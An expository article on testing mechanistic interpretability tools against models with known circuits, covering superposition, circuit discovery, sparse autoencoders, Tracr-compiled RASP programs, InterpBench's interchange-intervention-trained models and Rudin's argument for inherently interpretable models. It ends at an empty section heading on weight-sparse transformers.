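# Using sparse, legible models as ground truth for testing interpretability tools

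## Circuits, features and the missing ground truth

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers, in steps a person can follow. Researchers often compare this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They have built tools that automate part of the work and produce candidate explanations, in the form of a map of the parts behind some behaviour or a list of the concepts a layer encodes. These explanations are hard to check for an ordinary language model, because training produces millions or billions of numbers with no documentation, and nobody has the correct answer, the ground truth, to compare them with. Some researchers therefore test their tools on small models whose workings they already know, because they wrote the model themselves or trained it to stay simple enough to read.

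### The transformer as a running total

Almost all of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave an account of what happens next that later work on circuits has largely adopted. Each token's vector begins a residual stream, a running total that passes up through the layers. A layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in:

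$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

Here $h^{l}$ is a token's stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is what the layer's attention heads added, and $f^{l}$ is what its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) added. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention heads move information between tokens. A head working at one token gives each earlier token a weight, reads from their streams, and writes the weighted mixture into the current token's stream. An MLP layer works on each token separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and writes the result back. After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

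Each component adds its output to the same total, so every later component can read that output. It is therefore natural to draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output can reach another's input. A circuit is the subset of these nodes and edges that carries out a particular behaviour. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a circuit of two heads that continues repeated text. Suppose the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", has already occurred, and "D" occurs again. One head has written into the stream at "urs" that the previous token was "D". The other head, at the new "D", matches on that information and raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

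### Features and superposition

The edges carry features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction in the network's activations (the values its components take on a given input). The more strongly the property holds, the further the activation vector extends along that direction. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, or as any property that humans understand. They tentatively settled on properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular.

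A space has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Networks can store more features than that by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

This can happen with just three features in two dimensions. Suppose the features take only values of zero or more, and their directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), have length 1 and are 120° apart. We can read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and setting any negative result to zero, as the common ReLU function does.

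| Features switched on (value 1) | Activation | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered exactly, and two active together are each recovered at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that no decoder could then distinguish this arrangement with all three features on from the same arrangement with all three off.

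This trade-off works well when features are rarely active. If each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently, then about 99% of the inputs with any active feature have only one, and it can be read perfectly. Elhage and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

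Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated things, so interpreting a network one neuron at a time does not work. Superposition is the usual explanation for them, but not the only possible one. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features whose perpendicular directions are rotated 45° from the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the features' directions do not overlap.

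### What the tools take in and put out

Circuit discovery is the automatic search for the circuit behind a behaviour. The researcher supplies the model, prompts that bring the behaviour out and a way of scoring it, and the tool returns a set of edges. The standard exercise is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should prefer "Mary" to "John" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the main methods, which differ in how they choose edges. ACDC removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the score by more than a set threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the importance of edges instead of testing each one. Edge pruning learns an on/off switch for every edge, aiming to preserve the behaviour while switching off as many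 edges as possible. With all of these methods, a person still has to work out what the remaining edges do.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) goes after features. It is a small separate network, and it takes in the activations that the model produces at one chosen place over a large amount of text. Its output is a list of directions, together with a statement, for any given activation, of how much of each direction is present. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, an encoder turns the activation $a$ into a vector $f$ of "latents", and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

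$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is a ReLU or something like it, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions the tool reports. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \mathcal{S} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $\mathcal{S}$ penalises having many latents active at once, and the optional last term keeps latents from falling permanently silent. Some variants drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest latents. The hope is that if the model's activations really are sums of a few features drawn from a long list, the cheapest way to rebuild them from few parts will be to learn that list. Nothing in the loss refers to what the model does with an activation afterwards.

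### Ablation and faithfulness

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means overwriting its activation while the model runs and observing the effect on the output. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation with its average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation (also called patching) with its value on a different input, typically the same sentence with other names. Zero ablation removes everything the component carried, while the other two remove only what varies between prompts and keep what is constant. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the choice of ablation partly determines what the task is. Under zero ablation, a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) has to include the components that determine that a name should come next. Mean ablation over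 similar sentences preserves the contribution of those components, so the circuit only has to pick the right name.

The two kinds of answer can differ greatly. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with the values they took on other capital questions also did almost nothing. The activations barely changed from question to question, so zeroing had removed a near-constant signal that the answer depended on. Yavuz found no sign that this signal carried information about a particular capital, such as Paris, although the zeroing result alone could suggest that the neurons hold knowledge about capitals.

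Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the model performs. Circuit researchers use the name for a narrower measure, which is how much of the performance remains after they ablate everything outside the proposed circuit. For IOI, they usually report the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names in the ablated model as a percentage of the gap in the full model. The researchers who first mapped the IOI circuit, in the language model GPT-2 small, reported 87%. Miller and colleagues rescored the same circuit with other reasonable settings. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the median score well above 100%, and resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.

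Even a perfect and stable score would not show that the intact model does the task the way the circuit does. The score is measured with most of the network disabled, so it shows only that the remaining parts can do the task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 different circuits that each reproduced the behaviour without error, and on average over 500 consistent ways of reading each circuit as logic gates. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow the 85 to one.

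The problem seems to persist in models much larger than six neurons. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits while penalising overlap with circuits they had already found. They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 of roughly 32,500 edges, and each scored 100% with everything else set to zero. The two circuits shared 96 edges, a 4.1% overlap, which is about what chance would produce. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of similar non-uniqueness in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 contains many working mechanisms for one task. Another possibility is that the optimiser, free to choose from 32,500 edges, assembled circuits that work but that the model never relied on. Testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the circuit would pass under either one.

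Separately trained networks can also perform the same task in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small recurrent networks that tracked, with perfect accuracy, whether a string of bits had contained an odd or even number of ones. The smallest set of units that carried out the task contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An explanation of how one network solves a problem therefore may not apply to another.

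Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter to everyone. Someone who only wants to predict or steer a model can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. But it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know which computation the model is running, which is what interpretability tools are usually claimed to show.

### Judging tools without an answer key

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tracr* that because nobody knows what program a trained transformer has learned, it is unclear whether an attempt to interpret it has succeeded. Researchers use proxies instead. They prefer circuits that are small and preserve the model's behaviour, and SAEs that reconstruct activations accurately and have latents that are easy to label.

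The SAE proxies can mislead, and researchers have caught this even without ground truth. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE trained on reconstruction error that used 593 latents for a single direction, though that direction had no real effect on the model's behavior after the first token. A variant trained to preserve the model's output used only two. Activations varied a great deal along this direction, and squared error rewards an SAE for capturing variation whether or not the model uses it.

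The usual automated test of labels has a language model describe a latent, then scores how well the description predicts when the latent will fire. Shi and colleagues found that SAEs with parts frozen at their random starting values, or with directions kept close to those values, scored 0.87 on this test, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Other parts of those SAEs still learned, so the result does not show that trained directions are worthless, but it does make a high score weak evidence that a tool has found anything the model uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that when an SAE scores badly, researchers who don't know the true features cannot tell why.

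Much of the work on models that people can read relies on sparsity, a word with several meanings. Weight sparsity means that most of the network's weights are exactly zero for every input, so each neuron is connected to only a few others. In the sparsest models from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025), about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Activation sparsity means that most neurons are inactive on a given input, though the network may still be fully connected. The same models have mild activation sparsity, with one activation in four nonzero, and an SAE imposes activation sparsity on its own latents. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, are sometimes called sparse too, but nearly all their weights are nonzero, and Gao and colleagues class them as dense, along with ordinary transformers.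 Only weight sparsity reduces the number of connections a person has to follow when tracing a circuit.

Researchers have responded to the lack of ground truth with two strategies. One is to build small models with known circuits and test whether interpretability tools recover them. These models can be compiled from programs, as Tracr does, trained to follow a prescribed circuit, as in the benchmark InterpBench, or trained with sparse weights. The other strategy is to make capable models readable, through weight-sparse training or other design constraints, so that understanding them depends less on such tools.

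## The case for testing tools on models with known circuits

If an interpretability tool gives the wrong answer about a small model whose workings we know, we have no reason to trust its answer about a large model we don't understand. Lindner and colleagues compare current interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at "familiar, well-understood shapes". Their compiler, Tracr, turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, which gives researchers a model with known workings to test tools on.

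The people who build these models do not claim that doing well on them proves a tool works. Lindner and colleagues want researchers to treat the tests as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique". *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes its collection of small trained transformers as "a worst-case analysis", meaning that a tool which cannot recover accurate circuits there will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. This is the same reasoning as for the minimum bar, though the phrase is a little confusing because the worst case in computer science is normally the hardest input, and these models are easy ones that each perform a single task.

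### What a failure shows, and what a pass shows

*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) states the premise that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, whose weights are sparser and simpler. If that is right, a method that fails on compiled transformers cannot interpret trained ones either. Passing is therefore necessary for a tool to be trustworthy, but not sufficient, because a method might handle simple weights and not complicated ones.

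A failure on a test model counts against a tool only if the model has the properties that the tool was designed for. Lindner and colleagues allow that some methods might rely on properties that real models have and compiled models lack. An SAE, for example, looks for features that are rarely active, while a compiled model may contain variables that are active at nearly every token. If an SAE did poorly on such a model, we would learn little about how it performs on a language model.

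Passing a test on a compiled model is weaker evidence for a tool if a bad tool could easily pass too. Some components of a compiled model have only zero weights, because the program doesn't need them. A tool that just listed the components with nonzero weights would often name exactly the right ones, but it would be useless on a dense model, where every component has nonzero weights. Thurnherr and Scheurer therefore recommend compiled models for testing tools but not for developing them. Someone who adjusts a tool until it does well on compiled models may build in this kind of shortcut. Gupta and colleagues object to tuning tools on compiled models for much the same reason. Lindner and colleagues offer Tracr for both testing and development, though they also warn against tools that exploit how easy its models are to read.

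We need to be sure what a test model computes, and the model should be hard enough to read that a bad tool would fail. Researchers began with compiled models, whose computations are known but easy to read, and then looked for ways to make the models harder to read without losing the known answer.

### RASP, a programming language for transformers

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. They chose its operations to match what transformer layers can do. Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence with one entry per input token. A program starts from two sequences, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on).

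Elementwise operations work on each entry separately, as an MLP does. On the input "x a c x", `tokens == "x"` gives 1, 0, 0, 1, where 1 means true.

Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions, and together they correspond to an attention head. `select` compares every position with every other according to some rule and produces a grid of true and false values. For each row of the grid, `aggregate` averages a sequence over the positions marked true. To reverse the word "hey", a program selects for each position the one equally far from the other end of the word. Each row then has only one true entry, so `aggregate` just copies the letter at that position.

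The standard example is a program called `frac_prevs`, which calculates at each position what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The second line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages `is_x` over them. On "x a c x" this comes to

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13&0\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\ \tfrac12\\ \tfrac13\\ \tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

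RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer runs a fixed number of layers on every input. It is also limited to tasks that a person knows how to program. Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in it.

Small transformers trained on data sometimes learn computations that resemble RASP programs. Weiss and colleagues wrote a RASP program that, for each token in a sequence, counts how many distinct tokens occur equally often. They then trained a transformer on the same task while also training its attention to match the program's pattern. It reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention closely matched the program's. Because the training supplied the solution, this shows only that gradient descent can learn a RASP program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026)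 instead extracted programs from small transformers already trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks. It often recovered short, readable programs from models that also worked on inputs longer than those in training. This makes RASP a reasonable source of test circuits for algorithmic tasks, though it is not evidence about how large language models handle ordinary text.

### How Tracr compiles a program

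Tracr turns a RASP program into a transformer in six steps. For `frac_prevs` they go as follows.

1. Tracr traces the program into a graph. `tokens` and `indices` are the starting points, `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and on the selector built from `indices`.
2. It works out which values each variable can take. `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be any of a short list of fractions. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the length of the input are.
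3. It translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed blocks. `is_x` becomes a small MLP, and the select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head. The selector fixes where the head attends, and `aggregate` fixes what the head reads and writes.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it depends on. The head needs `is_x`, so the MLP has to come first. But a transformer layer always begins with attention, so the model needs two layers, and the first attention block and the last MLP do nothing.
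5. It lays out the residual stream and gives every variable dimensions of its own, which no other variable ever uses. The published `frac_prevs` model has 14 dimensions. Six record which token is present, five record its position and one always holds the value 1. The last two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.
6. It writes out the weight matrices in the format of an ordinary transformer, though without layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers include.

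When the compiled model runs on "x a c x", the first attention block leaves the stream unchanged. The first MLP then fills in `is_x`, and the second attention block fills in `frac_prevs`:

| Position | Token | `is_x` | Attention weight on each token so far | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 1/4 | 2/4 = 1/2 |

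Tracr puts a special start token in front of every input, and if the head counted it, the outputs would be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. The start token is there because a RASP selector may select nothing, while a real attention head's weights always add up to 1, so some token must receive that weight. By default, Tracr gives each selected token an attention score of 100, the start token 50 and all other tokens 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so the start token's weight is about $e^{-50}$ times that of a selected token, which is effectively zero. If the selector selects nothing, the start token has the highest score and takes almost all the weight.

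Other programs use the start token in their computation. Lindner and colleagues describe one that sorts numbers by counting how many others are smaller than each. An attention head can only average, so it cannot count directly. Tracr has the head attend equally to the smaller numbers and the start token, and read a 1 from the start token and 0 from everything else. In the list 3, 5, 4, 2, three numbers are smaller than 5, so the head spreads its attention over four tokens and outputs 1/4. The next MLP inverts this and subtracts 1, which gives 3, and a second head moves the 5 to position 3, the last place when counting from zero. To analyse this model correctly, a tool would have to identify the start token as part of a counting mechanism.

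Some RASP programs need rewriting before Tracr can compile them. RASP lets a programmer combine two selectors with "or", so that a position counts if it meets either condition. Adding the two sets of scores in one attention head does not reproduce this, because a position that meets both conditions scores twice as high as one that meets only one, and the exponential in the softmax gives it nearly all the attention. Lindner and colleagues prove that no choice of weights solves this problem, except for selectors of a very restricted kind. Tracr therefore does not accept combined selectors, but they still compiled programs for all the tasks in the paper that introduced RASP.

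### What the known answer is good for

We know that the `frac_prevs` circuit consists of the first MLP and the second attention head, and we know what each does. This lets us score a tool in ways that are impossible with an ordinary model. If a tool returns both components and also the first attention block, its recall is 100% because it found the whole circuit, but its precision is 67% because only two of the three components it returned belong there. *MIB* (2025), a large benchmark for interpretability methods that mostly uses ordinary language models, calls faithfulness "a fuzzy and unbound metric" and names precision and recall as the ideal measures.

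Knowing the circuit also shows what a tool has missed when its output looks fine. Researchers commonly train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from a model's activations, and take success as a sign that the model represents the property there. A probe for "this token is an x" would already succeed on the input to `frac_prevs`, before the MLP has computed `is_x`, because the input embedding records which token is present. Anyone who knows the program can see that the probe has not located any computation.

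Two compiled models can also behave the same way but use different mechanisms. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two RASP programs that both detect an "a" followed directly by a "b". One uses a single joint rule. The other checks separately whether the previous token is "a" and whether the current one is "b", then combines the results. The compiled models agreed at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of up to four letters. A tool that gave the same account of both models would be wrong about at least one, and testing their outputs on those strings could not reveal the error. Chen and colleagues found two IOI circuits in GPT-2, and nobody can say which one the model uses, if either. The mechanism of each compiled model is known because the compiler built it in.

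A newer reason to use synthetic models is that language models have begun to do interpretability research. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents a circuit and asked them to explain what each component did. On a circuit such as the one for IOI, an agent could repeat what it had read in published papers. Khan and colleagues excluded the IOI models and used models derived from RASP programs instead. The source program gives the role of every component, so they could grade the explanations as well as the circuits.

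### Who writes the programs

One model can be enough to show that a tool fails, but comparing tools takes many models, and the RASP programs they are compiled from are awkward to write. For TracrBench, Thurnherr and Scheurer chose 121 simple algorithms and asked a version of GPT-4 to write a RASP program for each. They accepted a program only if it passed five checks. It had to run without errors, agree with an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's own validator and compile successfully. Finally, because a correct program does not always produce a correct transformer, the compiled transformer had to give the right results on the same 1,000 inputs.

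GPT-4 wrote 49 of the 121 programs correctly, and the researchers wrote the other 72 themselves. They then set aside 20 programs as examples and tested several models on the remaining 101. The best, GPT-4-turbo, solved 57, mostly the easier ones, with the examples in its prompt and up to five attempts at each task. It could write 96% of the same algorithms in Python, so the difficulty was in writing them in RASP.

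These results are from 2024, and Thurnherr and Scheurer expected the limits to shrink as models improved. A language model may also be unnecessary. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (2026) presents the first automatic methods for verifying programs in C-RASP, a variant of RASP, and for generating them from positive and negative examples.

Most TracrBench programs have between 3 and 10 RASP operations, although the longest has 43. The largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters.

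### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues point out that a Tracr model bears little resemblance to a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero, it has no superposition, and it uses only a small part of its activations for the task. Lindner and colleagues had already tried compressing compiled models into fewer dimensions, but this leaves the unused components empty and may change how the model computes its answer.

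The models in InterpBench are semi-synthetic. Gradient descent sets their weights, as in an ordinary transformer, but the training also forces each step of a known program to happen in a particular component. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method, called interchange intervention training, to give networks for vision and language tasks a structure already known to be right. Gupta and colleagues use it in InterpBench to build models for testing interpretability tools.

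An interchange intervention is a resample ablation in which we run a model on one input, the base, but give one internal variable the value it takes on another input, the source. A program also has internal variables, so we can do this to both the program and the network and compare the results. For example, let the base for `frac_prevs` be "x a c x" and the source be "a x x x". If we replace `is_x` in the program with its values on the source, 0, 1, 1, 1, the output changes from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. Suppose we have assigned `is_x` to the MLP in the network's first layer. If this MLP computes `is_x` and the rest of the network uses it as the program does, replacing the MLP's output with its output on the source should also change the network's answer to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4.

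The training loss penalises any difference between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{Int}(P, b, s, V),\; \text{Int}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)$$

Here $P$ is the program, $N$ the network, $V$ a variable in the program and $\Pi(V)$ the part of the network assigned to it. $\text{Int}(M, b, s, V)$ is the output of $M$ on the base $b$ when $V$ is set to the value it takes on the source $s$. Geiger and colleagues prove that if this loss reaches zero, the program is a correct high-level description of the network, meaning that matching interventions on the two always have matching effects.

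They illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "and". It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units. The first unit should stand for the first input and the second unit for the second. At the start their values are

$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

and the network answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1. It gets all four possible inputs right. With both inputs on, the sum is 1.05, and with only one on it is at most 0.55.

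If we take the base (0, 1) and replace $h_1$ with its value on the source (1, 0), the first unit should now represent a 1. The second already does, so the answer should be "true". But the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, and the network answers "false". Each unit carries a little information about the other's input, and the sum doesn't exceed 1 without those small contributions. Of the 32 possible interventions, 6 give the wrong answer, so the accuracy is 81.25%. A single training update on one of the six failed cases raises the first unit's main weight to about 0.50 and the second's to about 0.55, with small changes to the output weights and threshold. After that, all 32 interventions give the right answer. The network answers every ordinary input correctly both before and after the update, so testing on inputs alone could not have revealed the difference.

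### Keeping the rest of the network out of it

Interchange intervention training only intervenes on components that have a role in the program, so nothing stops the others from influencing the output. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network with three nodes that learns to compute $3x + 2$, where only the first node is supposed to be part of the circuit. If the first node computes $3x + 2$, the second adds $x$, and the third subtracts $x$, the network's output is always correct and every intervention on the first node has the expected effect. But if we run the network on $x = 4$ and replace the second node's value with its value for $x = 1$, the output falls from 14 to 11.

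This would make the network unsuitable for testing tools. A good circuit-discovery tool would detect that the second node affects the output and include it in the circuit, but that would count as an error under the answer key.

Strict interchange intervention training adds a second loss to prevent this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; \text{Int}(N, b, s, U)\big)$$

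$U$ is a component with no role in the program, and $y_b$ is the correct output for the base input. Replacing the value of $U$ should not change the output, and training penalizes the network if it does. A third loss penalizes wrong answers when there is no intervention.

The strict loss seems to work. In networks that Gupta and colleagues trained without it, components outside the circuit often affected the output. In the 16 main models trained with it, replacing such a component usually changed none of the outputs, and never more than 9% of them. However, the strict loss still allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant, which zero ablation would remove but an interchange intervention would not.

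### The 86 models of InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues started from 85 RASP programs, 26 that GPT-4 wrote and 59 from TracrBench. They compiled each with Tracr and trained a new transformer to follow the compiled one. The new models have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two. The extra heads have no role in the program, so they test whether a tool can rule out irrelevant heads. Within each layer, they randomly assigned the program's heads to heads of the new model.

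The main models used between 20,000 and 120,000 randomly generated inputs per task. Training continued until the network responded correctly to every intervention in a validation set, whether on components inside or outside the circuit. This usually took between one and eight hours on a single GPU. In the finished `frac_prevs` model, the MLP in the first layer computes `is_x` and one head in the second layer does the averaging, as in the compiled version, but the weights look like those of a trained network.

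The 86th model performs indirect object identification, using a simplified version of the circuit that researchers mapped in GPT-2 small. One step finds a name that occurs twice, a second passes this information on, and a third raises the scores of all names except the repeated one. Each step has a whole layer to itself, so the ground truth is coarser than for the other models. Training a similar model for MIB took 70 hours on one H100, a much faster processor. The compute needed for strict training seems to grow quickly as the task gets closer to real language.

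Later users of the collection have found it less varied than its size suggests. For *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) had to check which models were really different, because they wanted to train a circuit-finding network on some and test it on others. By their count, 84 of the 86 models come from RASP programs and two perform versions of IOI. One of the 84 is defective as released, and another 48 have the same circuit as one of 8 models that they kept, which leaves 35. Many of the tasks only apply a function, such as squaring or sine, to each number in a list, which a single MLP can do. Khan and colleagues found that the 84 circuits average 1.94 components.

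Adding to the collection is also hard. Tan and colleagues applied the same method to 30 more programs from TracrBench. One did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, leaving only 8. These failures don't harm the benchmark if someone catches them, but they suggest that strict training works best on the simplest programs, which a weak tool is also most likely to get right.

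### Several circuits in one model

Each InterpBench model performs only one task, so it has too few features to need superposition, which is why Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on their models. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024), Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso tried to fill this gap by training transformers to perform several tasks at once, with the circuits for different tasks running through the same MLP. They hoped gradient descent would then produce polysemantic neurons on its own, in a network whose circuits were still known.

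The model performs four hand-designed tasks. One is to decide whether a string of brackets is balanced, and another is to decide whether it has more opening than closing brackets. The other two are to remove repeated letters, either only when the repeats are adjacent or wherever they occur. The circuits were combined in one model after a check that a transformer could learn each of them separately. A token at the start of the input specifies which task to perform. Each task has its own attention heads, and the tasks share only the MLPs.

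Interchange interventions get complicated in a model that uses a task token to choose between tasks. If the base is a string of brackets and the source is a string of letters, swapping the task token can give the bracket circuit letters it can't process. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such tokens with random ones from the circuit's own vocabulary.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also found a possible weakness in strict training. The original method intervenes on one unused component at a time. Two unused heads could both duplicate the same step of the circuit, so that when training disturbed one, the other would still supply the right value. The network would then pass every check while relying on components outside its official circuit. They therefore gave each unused component a 50% chance of being included in an intervention, so that training often disturbs several together. They also combined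 the three losses into a single update instead of three separate ones. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 models they added to InterpBench after their main evaluation.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso released their combined models but ran out of time before they could train any SAEs on them or check whether the neurons were polysemantic. In the test they had hoped to run, an SAE might fail to find the features that the tasks call for. They did not know how to tell whether the SAE was at fault or was correctly showing that training had not produced the intended circuits.

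## The case for building models that are interpretable from the start

Tests on models with known circuits can expose a bad interpretability tool, but researchers still cannot check a good tool's results on a large model. Some argue that it is better to train a model whose parts people can read, because a tool applied after training at best approximates what the model computes.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

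This argument predates today's language models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) applied it to the models that courts, hospitals and lenders use to make decisions about people. A common practice was to train a model too complicated for anyone to follow, then fit a simpler model to imitate it and present the simpler model as an explanation. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, people could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases are wrong has little reason to trust the explanation in any particular case.

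An explanation may predict a model's outputs well but rely on different inputs from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But this pattern in the scores did not establish how COMPAS calculates them. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

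Rudin instead proposes restricting the form of the model so that a person can follow it. Three rules about age and number of past crimes predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin therefore calls it a myth that interpretable models are always less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms that Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped more, because it revealed errors in the data that the team could then fix.

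The claim about accuracy does not carry over easily to language models, because text lacks the meaningful columns of tabular data and nobody has found a short list of rules that can generate good prose.

The claim that explanations must be wrong also needs qualifying. Circuit discovery examines a model's internals instead of imitating its outputs, and a perfect explanation doesn't have to be as complicated as the model. The RASP program for `frac_prevs` is a complete account of its compiled transformer and is much easier to read than the weights. But we have that program because the transformer was compiled from it. Rudin's view allows for this case, since a model with a fully faithful and readable explanation already counts as interpretable. It is unclear whether training a language model produces anything that a readable explanation could fit.

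*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary training gives us no reason to expect a model to have the structure that interpretability tools assume, because training rewards the model only for predicting text. The researchers work at Guide Labs, which builds interpretable language models. For example, a tool may measure how much a word matters by replacing it with a blank. If the model never saw blanks in training, its output may show how it reacts to unfamiliar input rather than how it used the word.

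They also point out that equally accurate models can work in different ways, as the 30 small recurrent networks did. If designers decide in advance which parts of a model their explanations will refer to, they can at least explain every run in the same terms.

The argument for building models that are interpretable from the start is that interpretability tools applied after training are not guaranteed to work. This does not show that the tools fail, and testing them on models with known circuits is one of the few ways to find out whether they do.

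### Training a transformer with few connections

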